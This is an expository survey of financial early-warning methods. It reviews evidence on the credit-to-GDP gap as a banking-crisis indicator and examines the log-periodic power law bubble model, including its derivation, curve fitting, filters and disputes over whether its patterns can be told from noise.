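Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) ran the fullest test done when the rule was new, in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*. They compared the gap with other indicators in 36 countries, using quarterly data that began in 1960 at the earliest. The data on the gap covered 36 banking crises. They counted an alarm as correct if a crisis began within three years, and ignored alarms in the two years after a crisis started.

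| Alarm threshold (gap, in points) | Crises caught | Ordinary quarters with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

At a threshold of 10, the gap signalled 24 of the 36 crises. Drehmann and colleagues found that it had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio of the indicators that signalled at least two-thirds of crises, followed by credit growth and property prices. Bank profits were almost useless as a warning. The cost of insuring banks' debt against default was low before the crises of 2007 and 2008, although the data on it covered only four crises.

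The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how often crises occur, which in the sample was about once every 20 to 25 years. In a 25-year cycle, leaving out the two years after the crisis, 12 quarters fall within three years of the next crisis and 80 do not. With a threshold of 10, the gap would give at most 8 correct alarms and about 9 false ones, so at best nearly half would be correct. With a threshold of 2, where the capital requirement begins under the Basel guide, it would give at most 11 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a rule that starts with a small capital requirement.

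The results are also partly fitted to past crises. The one-sided filter kept later data out of each trend estimate, but researchers picked the smoothing parameter and the thresholds after seeing most of the crises in the sample. The 2007 crisis provides better evidence, because Borio and Lowe had proposed the indicator five years before it. The indicator signalled that crisis in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Spain.

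The gap missed that crisis in Germany, where it averaged −11 points in the year before, and gave almost no sign of it in Switzerland, where the average was about 1. Banks in both countries lost money on foreign investments, which a domestic credit ratio does not capture. The Basel Committee calculated an average gap of 17 points for Australia in 2007, but the country had no banking crisis.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) repeated the comparison in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, using data from 26 countries from 1980 to 2012 and measuring performance by the area under the ROC curve. Of the six indicators, the gap performed best between two and five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, borrowers' interest and repayments as a share of income performed better.

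In a larger sample of 53 countries, they found that the gap was less useful in emerging markets, where it was only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting a crisis more than three years ahead. They attributed this weak result to the small number of crises, no more than ten, but that is also too few to show that the gap works in those markets.

### Criticism of the trend

Most criticism of the gap concerns the trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the gap American officials would have calculated at the time with the gap calculated later from the full data. They collected 63 successive editions of the credit and GDP figures so that each real-time estimate used only data available then.

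The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from the filter, with little due to corrections to the statistics. The end of a fitted curve can move a lot when new data arrive, and the one-sided method uses only end points. Regulators following the real-time gap would have required a buffer in the fourth quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, when the economy was recovering from a recession and the final gap did not justify one. Edge and Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that acting on these signals could have cut lending substantially, although it would have raised interest rates on loans only modestly.

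The BIS economists reply that hindsight does not make the gap a better predictor. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested a gap calculated using later data that supervisors could not have had at the time, and found that it predicted crises less well than the real-time gap except in the last year before a crisis. The American case suggests why. US credit kept growing rapidly after 2003, and including those years presumably raised the estimated trend for 2001 and 2003, making borrowing in those years look normal. But the later boom ended in a crisis. An official who had imposed a buffer in 2003 and kept it would have been four years early, but American banks would have entered 2007 with more capital.

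This is a good defence of using the gap as a warning signal, but a weaker defence of using it to measure how much credit is excessive. The Basel formula also uses it as a measure, setting a larger capital buffer for a gap of 9 than for a gap of 5.

In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2017), the econometrician James Hamilton argued that the filter creates patterns that are not in the underlying data, and that filtered values at the end of a series differ greatly from those in the middle. He added that a formal statistical treatment usually gives a smoothing parameter far below even 1,600. He proposed instead using a regression to predict the series some quarters ahead from its four most recent values, and treating the prediction error as the deviation from trend.

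Drehmann and Yetman, two BIS economists, answered Hamilton in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter – at least to generate credit gaps* (2018). They defended the gap on its record in predicting crises, whatever its statistical foundations. In *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises*, Hamilton's method did poorly when applied to each country separately. When it used the same coefficients for every country, it did slightly better than the Basel gap, making about one fewer wrong call in ten years.

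So Hamilton may be right about the filter, but this may make little difference to the warnings. The comparison also suggests that the Basel formula isn't special, since several measures of unusually fast credit growth give similar alarms, as one would expect from Lof and Jylhä's result.

SEACEN's *Credit where credit is due*, from a research and training centre for Asian central banks, warned against using the gap mechanically because the filter that estimates the trend relies heavily on data from the distant past. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested this by calculating the gap twice for each of 100 artificial credit histories, starting five years later the second time. After ten years, the two versions typically differed by less than half a point, but in a quarter of cases one was higher by about 4 points or more. By then, the difference usually had no effect on the buffer. They recommend using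 at least ten years of data, and more caution when the data begin near the top or bottom of a credit cycle.

The gap can also stop signalling during a long boom. If credit grows fast for many years, the trend eventually catches up and the gap shrinks, even though borrowers have not reduced their debt. In the Netherlands the gap signalled a crisis from 1998 to 2004, but the banking crisis came only in 2008.

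### China's large gap

China's credit-to-GDP gap in the mid-2010s was among the largest recorded for a major economy. Credit had grown much faster than GDP since the government's stimulus programme of 2008 and 2009. The gap was already above the upper Basel threshold of 10 percentage points in 2013, and the BIS put it at 30.1 points in the first quarter of 2016. The Basel buffer guide stops rising at the upper threshold, so the buffer under the guide would have been 2.5% in both years.

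Chinese regulators left the countercyclical buffer at zero and used other tools. In 2016 the central bank began to grade banks on measures that included their capital and credit growth, and in 2017 it extended the assessment to investment products that banks kept off their balance sheets. That same year the banking regulator started a campaign against complicated lending between financial firms, much of which was a way around limits on credit. New rules in 2018 restricted the asset-management products that had funded much of this lending.

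The gap fell below 20 points by late 2017. Most of the decline came from the trend catching up with the credit ratio, which had stopped climbing but stayed high. No national banking crisis followed. The authorities took over Baoshang, a medium-sized bank, in 2019, and the property developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021, followed by several competitors, but the large banks continued to lend.

The alarm of early 2016 was false on the three-year horizon used by Drehmann and colleagues. Regulators may have averted a crisis when they restrained the riskiest lending soon after the gap peaked. Or a crisis may have been unlikely anyway, because the state controlled the largest banks and could order them to support one another, and because China owed relatively little to foreigners. Either explanation is consistent with a large gap followed by no crisis. The boom may also have led to heavy losses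 that appeared later and fell mainly on property developers, their creditors and home buyers.

The dates rule out part of the first account. An alarm given in early 2013 covered the three years to early 2016, which ended before the campaign against risky lending had properly begun. The campaign therefore cannot explain why no crisis came in those years, so the earlier alarms were false, or at best premature, whatever the regulators achieved afterwards.

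For the later alarms, the best test would compare countries with similar gaps whose governments did and did not act. But few countries have had a gap of 30 points, and governments are more likely to act where they have other reasons to worry. Drehmann and colleagues note that some of the false alarms in their data came before serious banking strains that never became a recorded crisis, possibly because officials stepped in.

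Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that if the buffer works, the statistical link between the gap and crises may weaken, which would be "a sign of success". That could well happen, but the link would also weaken if the gap had stopped being a good predictor for some other reason, so the gap's defenders would need separate evidence that the buffer was the cause.

### How regulators use the gap now

Regulators still calculate the gap, but few decisions depend on it alone. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the guidance, keeps the gap as a common starting point that authorities should publish regularly. They need not give it a dominant role, and they should check it against other evidence, such as asset prices and borrowers' ability to pay their debts. The committee advises that following the gap may be inappropriate if it has widened only because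 GDP fell.

The 2010 guidance already contained much of this, and national authorities used it early. By 2014 the Bank of England was using 18 core indicators, including the gap. Switzerland, Norway and India were watching a few other indicators alongside the gap.

The larger change is that authorities may now require a positive buffer in normal times, called a positive neutral rate. Under the original scheme, the buffer would usually have been zero, leaving supervisors nothing to release if a shock came without a credit boom. In December 2019 the Bank of England decided to aim for a buffer of about 2% in ordinary conditions, although the British gap was negative and the Basel formula gave zero. The rate was still 1% when the pandemic began, and in March 2020 the Bank cut it to zero to help banks keep lending.

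The 2026 guidance permits a positive neutral rate but does not require one. It adds another reason for having one, which is that banks in a crisis may be reluctant to let their capital fall below a required level and more willing to use it once the authorities have lowered the requirement. The guidance also describes a voluntary version of the buffer for a single type of lending, such as mortgages, to address booms that the national credit ratio might not show.

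Where an authority has a positive neutral rate, a buffer above zero is no longer necessarily a warning. If the neutral rate is 2%, only a buffer above 2% might indicate something unusual about credit. Anyone scoring the warnings therefore has to use the published gap, or work out from each authority's explanations when it thought risk had risen.

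## The log-periodic model of bubbles

The log-periodic power law (LPPL) uses only the history of a price to give a date, called the critical time, at which a bubble should end. The credit-to-GDP gap can show that lending has grown unusually fast, but it gives no date for a crisis. Didier Sornette, a physicist, developed the LPPL with several colleagues in the 1990s. By 2014 his group at ETH Zurich was using it to scan about 25,000 price series a day.

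The economic argument behind the curve, known as the JLS model, comes from *Crashes as Critical Points* by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette. In the model, traders imitate one another, which raises the risk of a crash. Investors need a higher return to accept that risk, so the price rises faster and faster until the bubble ends.

### Growth that speeds up

Savings at a fixed interest rate grow exponentially, by the same percentage each year. In a bubble, as Sornette defines it, the percentage itself keeps rising. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) illustrates this with a population that initially grows at 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. If the growth rate doubles each time the population does, the next doubling takes about 17 years and the one after that less than nine. These periods add up to 69.3 years, by which time the population would be infinite, so the growth pattern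 has to change before then.

Sornette and Cauwels attribute this kind of growth to positive feedback, in which a higher price leads to more buying. Some of this feedback comes from people who copy their friends or follow trends, and some is mechanical. For example, a bank that has sold call options, which let the holder buy shares at a set price, protects itself by buying more of the shares as their price rises.

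This definition of a bubble doesn't require an estimate of the asset's fundamental value, which economists rarely agree on. As a result, the model cannot show whether an asset is overpriced, and even a cheap share could be in a bubble.

### From imitation to the risk of a crash

The model centres on the crash hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance per day of a crash if one has not happened yet. Johansen and colleagues base it on a network in which each trader is in one of two states, such as buying or selling. Traders choose their state by combining the opinions of their immediate neighbours with a random signal that only they receive. When imitation is weak, the random signals dominate and buyers and sellers roughly balance. As imitation strengthens towards a critical level, large groups start to agree, and a small influence can make much of the market switch state. If these groups all sell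 at once, the price crashes. Physicists use similar equations to describe how atoms line up in a magnet.

Johansen and colleagues assume that imitation reaches the critical level at a time tc, and that the hazard rate rises as the remaining time shrinks:

h(t) = B′(tc − t)^(m − 1)

B′ is a positive constant and m is between 0 and 1, so the exponent is negative and the hazard rate rises without limit. If m is 0.5, the daily risk doubles each time the remaining time falls to a quarter of what it was.

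This is the weakest step in the derivation. Johansen and colleagues do not know what makes imitation strengthen, and they assume without proof that the hazard rate follows the same type of curve as the network's sensitivity to small influences. For traders on a square grid, that sensitivity rises with an exponent of 7/4, which would make the price infinite if the hazard rate had the same exponent. They therefore keep the shape of the curve but restrict the exponent on economic grounds. *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior* (2016) describes the formula as "postulated" and tries to derive it from percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected clusters form.

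### From the risk of a crash to the price

The next step assumes that the asset pays no dividends and that investors care only about the average outcome. Today's price must then equal the expected price tomorrow. If a crash would cut the price by a fraction κ (kappa), the expected loss per day is κ × h(t), and the price must rise by that much on each day without a crash. For example, if a crash would halve the price and has a 1% chance of happening today, the price must rise 0.5% if there is no crash.

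In the model, a greater risk of a crash makes the price rise because investors are assumed not to mind risk as long as the average return makes up for it. This assumption leaves out the fact that investors who learn of a danger often sell. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* restates it as requiring at least one investor who does not mind risk in this way and who bids the price up to the required level. *Critical Market Crashes*, Sornette's review of his work, also describes a version with the causation reversed, in which imitation drives up the price and the higher price raises the risk of a crash.

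Adding up the daily increases gives the path of the price. Suppose a price of 100 would double by the critical time, 400 days away, that a crash would halve it, and that m is 0.5. The model then gives these values:

| Days to critical time | Price if no crash yet | Chance of a crash per day | Daily rise | Chance of no crash so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 100% |
| 100 | 141 | 0.35% | 0.17% | 50% |
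| 25 | 168 | 0.69% | 0.35% | 35% |
| 4 | 187 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 29% |
| 0 | 200 | no limit | no limit | 25% |

Half of such bubbles would crash more than 100 days before the critical time, a quarter would crash in the last 100 days, and a quarter would reach the critical time without a crash. The critical time is the most likely date for the crash because the daily risk is highest then. Johansen and colleagues write that an earlier crash is "not very likely", but in this example its probability is 75%. In general, the chance of reaching the critical time without a crash is (starting price ÷ final price)^(1/κ), which is small for any large bubble unless the crash would be very severe.

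This makes a forecast harder to test, because the model may still be right if the market crashes three months before the forecast date or does not crash at all.

### The full formula

Real prices do not rise smoothly, and the model adds oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. They come from a different network. It starts with two linked traders, replaces the link with a diamond of four links that brings in two new traders, and then does the same to every new link, over and over. The result is a hierarchy in which a few traders have many connections and most have two. On this network, sensitivity to small influences rises in waves. With the waves included, the formula for the price is:

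ln E[p(t)] = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ln | natural logarithm |
| E[p(t)] | expected price at time t if no crash has happened yet |
| tc | critical time, when the bubble ends |
| A | logarithm of the expected price at the critical time |
| B | size of the accelerating trend, negative in a bubble because the price starts below its final level |
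| m | exponent that sets how sharply growth accelerates |
| C | size of the oscillations |
| ω (omega) | frequency of the oscillations, measured in the logarithm of the remaining time |
| φ (phi) | phase, which shifts the oscillations earlier or later |

The exponent m must be between 0 and 1 for the model to describe a bubble. If m were 1, the trend would be ordinary exponential growth, and if it were higher, growth would slow down. If m were 0 or less, the hazard rate would rise so fast that a crash before the critical time would be certain, and the price would have to become infinite to compensate for the risk. With m between 0 and 1, the growth rate becomes infinite at the critical time but the price does not. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) says that the condition m < 1 leaves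 some chance of escaping a crash, but the condition that does so is m > 0.

### How the oscillations give a date

The cosine term completes a cycle whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω). If ω is 2π, this factor is e, or about 2.72, so a peak 200 days before the critical time is followed by peaks about 74, 27 and 10 days before it. An ω of 2π, or about 6.28, is close to typical. Johansen and Sornette's *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets* reports an average ω of 6.36 ± 1.56 and an average m of 0.33 ± 0.18 in fits to more than thirty crashes.

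A forecaster can use the shrinking gaps between peaks to estimate the critical time. In this example, the first three peaks are 126 and then 47 days apart. If later gaps keep shrinking by the same factor, they add up to 27 days, so the critical time is 27 days after the third peak. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors, and if random trading delayed the third peak by 8 days, the estimated critical time would be about 22 days later.

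These are peaks in the cosine term and need not be peaks in the price. A hazard rate cannot be negative, so under the model the expected price never falls, and each oscillation appears as a faster rise followed by a slower one. Actual falls come from random noise. This requirement also limits the size of the oscillations:

|C| × √(m² + ω²) ≤ m × |B|

With m at 0.5 and ω at 2π, C can be at most 8% of B. In the example of the doubling price, the oscillations can then move the price by at most about 4% either way 200 days before the critical time, and by less than 1% ten days before it. Ordinary trading often moves prices by more than that, which helps explain why critics doubt that anyone can tell the pattern from noise.

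Many published fits break the rule. Two critics, Bree and Joseph, pointed out that the fitted curves in earlier papers often slope downwards for a time, which would require a negative risk of a crash. Sornette and colleagues called the point "well taken and convincing" but suggested that some bubbles may work differently. If so, the formula may still describe those bubbles, but the argument about investors and crash risk does not explain them.

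Sornette and Cauwels offer two other possible explanations for the oscillations. They note that people tend to form groups of about 4, 12 and 40, each three to four times as large as the last, and suggest that traders' imitation reflects this structure. They also describe a contest between investors who buy when a price looks low and trend followers who push it too far in either direction. Either mechanism might produce oscillations, but neither has been shown to produce the value of ω found in the fits.

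### Fitting the curve

To make a forecast, the analyst picks a stretch of past prices and looks for the seven parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the actual and fitted log-prices. Three of the parameters (A, B and C) are linear, so ordinary regression gives their best values once the other four are fixed. Those four (tc, m, ω and φ) are nonlinear and require a search. Many combinations fit better than any others close to them, and the search can stop at one that isn't the best overall. For years researchers used methods such as taboo search, which records the combinations already tried, but these methods could not guarantee finding the best one.

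Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, made the search easier by rewriting the oscillation as the sum of a cosine and a sine:

C cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ) = C1 cos(ω ln(tc − t)) + C2 sin(ω ln(tc − t))

C1 is C cos φ and C2 is C sin φ. The model is linear in both, so there is no need to search for the phase φ, and only tc, m and ω remain nonlinear. The search then takes each possible critical time tc in turn and finds the best m and ω for it. In tests on six-month windows of the Shanghai share index from 1999 to 2011, it never found more than three clearly separate candidates for the best fit.

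The curve still has seven adjustable parameters, so it is as flexible as before. Filimonov and Sornette warn that the procedure always produces some result, and they recall the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters.

Sornette and colleagues tested the older search method on artificial data. They used the formula to generate 240 days of prices with a critical time of day 300, added one of two kinds of noise, and fitted the curve to 200 series of each kind. The average estimate was day 296 or 295, depending on the noise, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. This suggests that the method can find a critical time when the pattern is present. But the test used a value of 0.02 for C, and the same paper's rule against negative risk would allow at most 0.007. The oscillations were therefore almost three times as large as the theory permits,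 which should have made the date easier to find, although the noise was also large.

The analyst also has to decide whether to fit the price or its logarithm. The derivation above gives the logarithm, because it assumes that a crash removes a fixed share of the price. According to *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, the price itself is the right choice if a crash instead removes a share of the gain made during the bubble, but Johansen and Sornette give the logarithm for that case, as do the 2011 clarifications. Johansen and Sornette fitted the index itself for 1929 and its logarithm for the Nasdaq bubble of 2000. Sornette and colleagues recommend trying both, which gives the analyst one more way to find a good fit.

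### Filters on the results

Fitting the model always produces parameter values, so researchers discard results whose values look wrong for a bubble. The first four filters below come from Filimonov and Sornette, and the last two from *Bubble Prediction of Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* (2022). The fitting window runs from t1 to t2.

| Filter | Purpose |
|---|---|
| m from 0.1 to 0.9 | growth accelerates but the price stays finite |
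| ω from 6 to 13 | oscillations are too slow to follow noise and too fast to be part of the trend |
| B below 0 | the price accelerates upwards |
| C between −1 and 1 | meant to keep the hazard rate positive |
| (ω ÷ 2π) × ln((tc − t1) ÷ (tc − t2)) above 2.5 | the window contains more than two and a half oscillations |
| (m × size of B) ÷ (ω × size of C) above 0.5 | oscillations are small compared with the trend |

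When ω is 2π, a window that runs from 400 to 40 days before the critical time contains 2.3 oscillations and fails the fifth filter, while one that starts on the same day but ends 20 days before the critical time contains 3.0 and passes. A slow oscillation can therefore pass only when the estimated critical time is close to the end of the window, relative to the window's length.

Some studies add a test of the differences between actual prices and the curve. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021), for example, requires these differences to shrink back towards zero over time, as they should if the price is following the curve.

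The filters do not fully enforce the theory. To rule out a negative hazard rate, the last ratio in the table would have to be at least about 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 lets through oscillations twice as large as the model allows. The limit on C is even looser in the example above, where the largest value the model allows is about 0.003.

Researchers also chose the ranges by looking at earlier bubbles, not all of which fit them. Johansen and Sornette counted the Nasdaq's rise before its fall in October 1978 as a log-periodic bubble with an ω of 4.5, a value that Filimonov and Sornette's filter would reject. For a fair test, researchers have to fix the filters before they look at the prices.

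### The confidence indicator

Nobody knows exactly when a bubble began, and a different starting date can give a different critical time. Sornette's group therefore fits the curve to many windows that end on the same day but start on different ones. The confidence indicator is the share of these windows whose fits pass the filters:

confidence indicator = windows that pass ÷ all windows

*Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (Gerlach, Demos and Sornette, 2018) used 691 windows for each date, from 30 to 720 days long. If the fits for 138 of them passed, the indicator would be 20%. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) used 141 windows. The fits that pass also give a range of critical times, which is more informative than a single date.

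The indicator uses only prices up to the day of the calculation, so a researcher can reconstruct what it would have shown in the past. *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021) treats a high value as a more reliable sign of a bubble and a low value as a fragile one, since a low value means that only a few windows show the pattern.

A value of 20% means that 20% of the fits passed, not that there is a 20% chance of a crash. In the Bitcoin study, neighbouring windows differ by only one day, so hundreds of them may pass or fail together. Values from different studies may not be comparable, because the study of non-fungible tokens divides by the number of fits with B below 0 instead of by all fits. If 10 of its 24 fits had a negative B and 5 of those passed, its indicator would be 50%, while the usual definition would give 21%. A warning also needs an alarm threshold and a period, which the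 formula does not supply.

### Bubbles without crashes and crashes without bubbles

The critical time marks the end of accelerating growth. A crash, a slow decline or a period of ordinary growth may follow, and the formula does not describe prices after that date. Johansen and Sornette list four Hong Kong bubbles, ending in 1971, 1978, 1980 and 1994, that fitted the curve and led to large corrections or long declines but no real crash.

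The model also excludes crashes caused by outside news, which Johansen and Sornette call exogenous. They call crashes that end a bubble endogenous. To see how common each type was, they looked for unusually large falls in currencies, share indices, bonds and gold. They fitted a curve to the sizes of ordinary falls and picked out those too large to fit the curve, a method they admit is "not quite objective". They classified a fall as endogenous if a log-periodic rise came before it, and otherwise looked for news that could explain it.

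| | All markets | Main share indices |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 25 | 19 |
| Exogenous | 22 | 10 |
| Part of Japan's long decline from 1990 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 31 |
| Endogenous share | 51% | 61% |

Sornette and colleagues later wrote that "about two-thirds" of crashes are endogenous, but the figure for all markets is barely half. It approaches two-thirds only for the main share indices, and only after excluding the two Japanese falls (19 of 29, or 66%) or counting them as endogenous (21 of 31, or 68%). *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, a later account of the same work, repeats the original counts.

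Some of the 49 falls are part of the same crash. The crash of October 1987 appears in the lists for several countries, and more than once in some of them. Johansen and Sornette classify it as endogenous in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong but as exogenous in Germany and Japan, where they found no log-periodic rise and attributed the fall to the American crash.

The classification depends less on news than the terms "endogenous" and "exogenous" suggest. The American market's fall in August 1998 counts as endogenous because the curve fitted the preceding rise, even though the fall coincided with Russia's default on its debt. A fall in the Hong Kong market in 1974 counts as exogenous, although Johansen and Sornette found no event that caused it. Sornette would explain the first case by saying that news can trigger a crash once a bubble has made the market unstable. Ghosh and colleagues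 similarly separate a country's weaknesses from the event that sets off a crisis.

A crash counts as endogenous only if the pattern preceded it, so the fact that every endogenous crash followed the pattern is not evidence for the model. The figure of 25 out of 49 is more informative, because it shows how often researchers who already knew the date of a large fall could find the pattern before it. But an investor needs to know how often a large fall follows the pattern, and a sample made up only of large falls cannot show that.

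## Whether log-periodic patterns can be told from noise

A log-periodic pattern before a crash is evidence of a bubble only if prices rarely produce the same pattern by chance. To test this, researchers have fitted the curve to ordinary periods and to artificial prices that contain no pattern. The share of artificial series that matched ranged from under 0.2% to about 85%, depending on what the researchers counted as a match.

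### Why the curve fits past prices

The fitting procedure returns a curve for any series of prices, and the curve tends to look like a good fit because share prices end most days close to where they began. The economist James Feigenbaum calculated in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that the correlation between one day's log-price and the next was 0.9994 for the S&P 500 from 1980 to September 1987. Such a series has long swings even when each daily change is random, and a flexible curve can follow a few of them closely.

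Feigenbaum fitted a nine-parameter version of the log-periodic curve to the S&P 500 before its large falls of 1974, 1987, 1997 and 1998. It accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the log-price. He then picked a fall of about 1% at random, a dip of 0.84% in December 1985. The curve accounted for 94% of the variation before that fall too.

The usual filters would reject the 1985 fit because its exponent was 3.5 and the model requires a value below 1. They would also reject the better of his two fits for 1987, which had an exponent of 1.06. Its squared error was 16% lower than that of the other fit, whose exponent of 0.74 is within the limit. A close fit therefore shows very little, and the case for the pattern depends on whether the parameters fall within the limits more often before crashes than at other times.

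Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, fitted the curve to the run-up to 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. For seven of the crashes, the fitted parameters fell within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had set after studying earlier crashes. The other four do not refute the model, which allows for crashes caused by outside news. The seven matches are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the run-up to an ordinary month would produce parameters within the same ranges.

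Some researchers still treat parameters inside the range as confirmation. Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets*, fitted the curve to the Tehran stock market's bubbles of 2020 and 2023 and found exponents of about 0.46 and 0.20. He argues that their similarity to values from earlier bubbles elsewhere supports a universal mechanism. But the filters commonly accept any exponent from 0.1 to 0.9, so two values this far apart are weak evidence for such a mechanism.

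### Sloppiness

A fit can pass every filter and still give an unreliable critical time. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano explain this by describing the model as sloppy, meaning that some combinations of parameters can change a great deal with almost no effect on the fit, while small changes in others ruin it. Moving the critical time usually has little effect on the squared error, because small adjustments to the phase and frequency of the oscillations make up for a later date.

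For the 834 trading days before the Hang Seng's 1987 crash, the valley's measured curvature was more than a billion times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. Part of this gap comes from the units, since a change of 1 is one day in the critical time but a very large change in the exponent.

Their simulation is easier to interpret. They took the curve fitted to the 1987 crash, added noise similar to the market's, and fitted the formula to 1,000 such series. The average estimate settled on the correct critical time about 60 trading days in advance. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of the individual estimates was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the range within two standard deviations of the true date runs from the present to 120 days ahead. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated prices followed the formula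 and the curve fits 1987 better than other crashes.

Brée and colleagues also left the oscillations out of the model when fitting real prices, and the estimate of the critical time became only slightly less precise. Most of the information about the date therefore seems to come from the acceleration of the price rather than from the shrinking gaps between peaks.

Sornette and colleagues accept that "sloppiness is real" but argue that a suitable procedure can deal with it. Besides varying the starting date, they search widely before refining a fit and keep many good fits instead of only the best one. They also question using the basic formula on a window of 834 days, because a more elaborate version fits long periods better, although they report using the basic formula themselves on windows of up to 1,500 days.

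The two sides' simulation results differ less than their conclusions do. The test by Sornette and colleagues described earlier, which used oversized oscillations, gave a standard deviation of a third of the remaining time rather than half.

An ensemble of fits can show that a predicted date is unstable, which a single fit cannot. But the estimates vary between windows because the model is sloppy, and Brée and colleagues see no guarantee that this variation matches the true uncertainty. The windows also overlap, so their errors are not independent. Sornette and colleagues have a better way to estimate the uncertainty. They cut the differences between the prices and the fitted curve into blocks of, say, 25 days, shuffle the blocks, add them back to the curve and fit again. This gives each fit new noise, but it assumes the fitted curve is true, so it can show how uncertain the date is if the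 pattern exists, but not whether the pattern exists.

In *Log-periodicity*, Grobys (2025) fitted the curve to monthly S&P 500 prices from 1871 to 2022, starting the search from 500 random points. The 263 searches that converged put the critical time anywhere from about two and a half years to 152 years after the end of the data, yet the best fit had a squared error only 0.1% below the median. This is an extreme case, since few people would look for one bubble in 150 years of prices. Three studies used daily prices from 1980 to 1986, a more usual length, and put the critical time 109, 158 and 294 trading days after the data ended, while the crash of October 1987 came after 202 trading days.

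### Daily changes before the 1987 crash

If the expected price follows a log-periodic curve, the expected daily changes must follow the slope of that curve. Feigenbaum tested the changes instead of the prices because the correlation between one day's change and the next was only 0.15, which makes chance swings much less likely to be mistaken for a pattern.

With data up to September 1987, the oscillating term was 4.5 times its standard error. Ordinary significance tables, by which this result would be overwhelming, do not account for the search that picked the best-fitting oscillation. Feigenbaum therefore simulated 20 random walks and fitted the same formula to each. One of the 20 had an oscillating term at least as strong, so the estimated probability of such a result by chance is about 5%.

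He then ended the data in June 1986. Both sides describe this as removing the last year, but the crash came 16 months later. Five of the 20 random walks now did as well as the real data. The best fit put the critical time at 19 June 1986, two weeks after the data ended. When he used the parameters that had fitted the full period, 14 of the 20 random walks did as well.

In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen replied that Feigenbaum had removed the 15% of the data closest to the critical time. The objection is reasonable because, at a typical frequency (ω = 2π), fewer than two oscillations fall between January 1980 and June 1986, and three or four fall from then to the end of September 1987. In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum answered that the remaining data still cover most of the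 supposed pattern.

If Sornette and Johansen are right, the pattern may be real but too faint to recognise until the last year or so, which would limit its use as an early warning. The statistical evidence is weak on both sides. If just one more of the 20 simulated random walks had shown a strong oscillation, the estimated probability for the full period would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

The log-periodic pattern is faint in daily data because the changes it predicts are about a tenth the size of ordinary daily movements. In 2006, Chang and Feigenbaum tried to overcome this with a Bayesian test that compared how probable the observed returns were under models with and without the pattern, averaged over plausible parameter values. The returns were more probable under the model without it.

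In *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (preprint 2009, published 2014), Lin, Ren and Sornette blamed this result on how the original model treats noise. In that model random shocks accumulate, so the price wanders further and further from the curve. Lin and colleagues added a force that pulls the price back towards the curve. With this change, the data before October 1987 were about 150 times as probable under the log-periodic model as under one without the pattern.

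The conclusion for 1987 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that prices return quickly to the curve after random movements. If they do, these movements should cancel out over time and leave the slow movements of the price fairly clean. Liberatore examined this in *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain* (2010). In the historical bubbles he studied, the noise was generally strong in the slow movements too, and would have hidden a log-periodic pattern even if there was one. Modellers still use the assumption, for example in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025).

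### The dispute over false positives

Lin and colleagues also measured how often the method finds a bubble in prices that have none. They used a GARCH model, a standard way to simulate returns in which calm and turbulent days cluster together, and set its parameters from the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008. They generated 2,000 price series of 750 to 1,500 days and fitted the curve to each. Fewer than 0.2% of the series met the method's limits on the curve's parameters.

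In the real index, 14 of 563 windows of 750 days (2.5%) met them. This is more than ten times the rate in the simulated data, and Lin and colleagues wrote that all of these windows preceded well-known crashes. But the windows start only 25 trading days apart, and the 14 come from just five episodes. Brée and colleagues counted a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks as a crash, which gave 12 crashes in the period. Only two of them followed one of the five episodes, so there were three false alarms and ten missed crashes.

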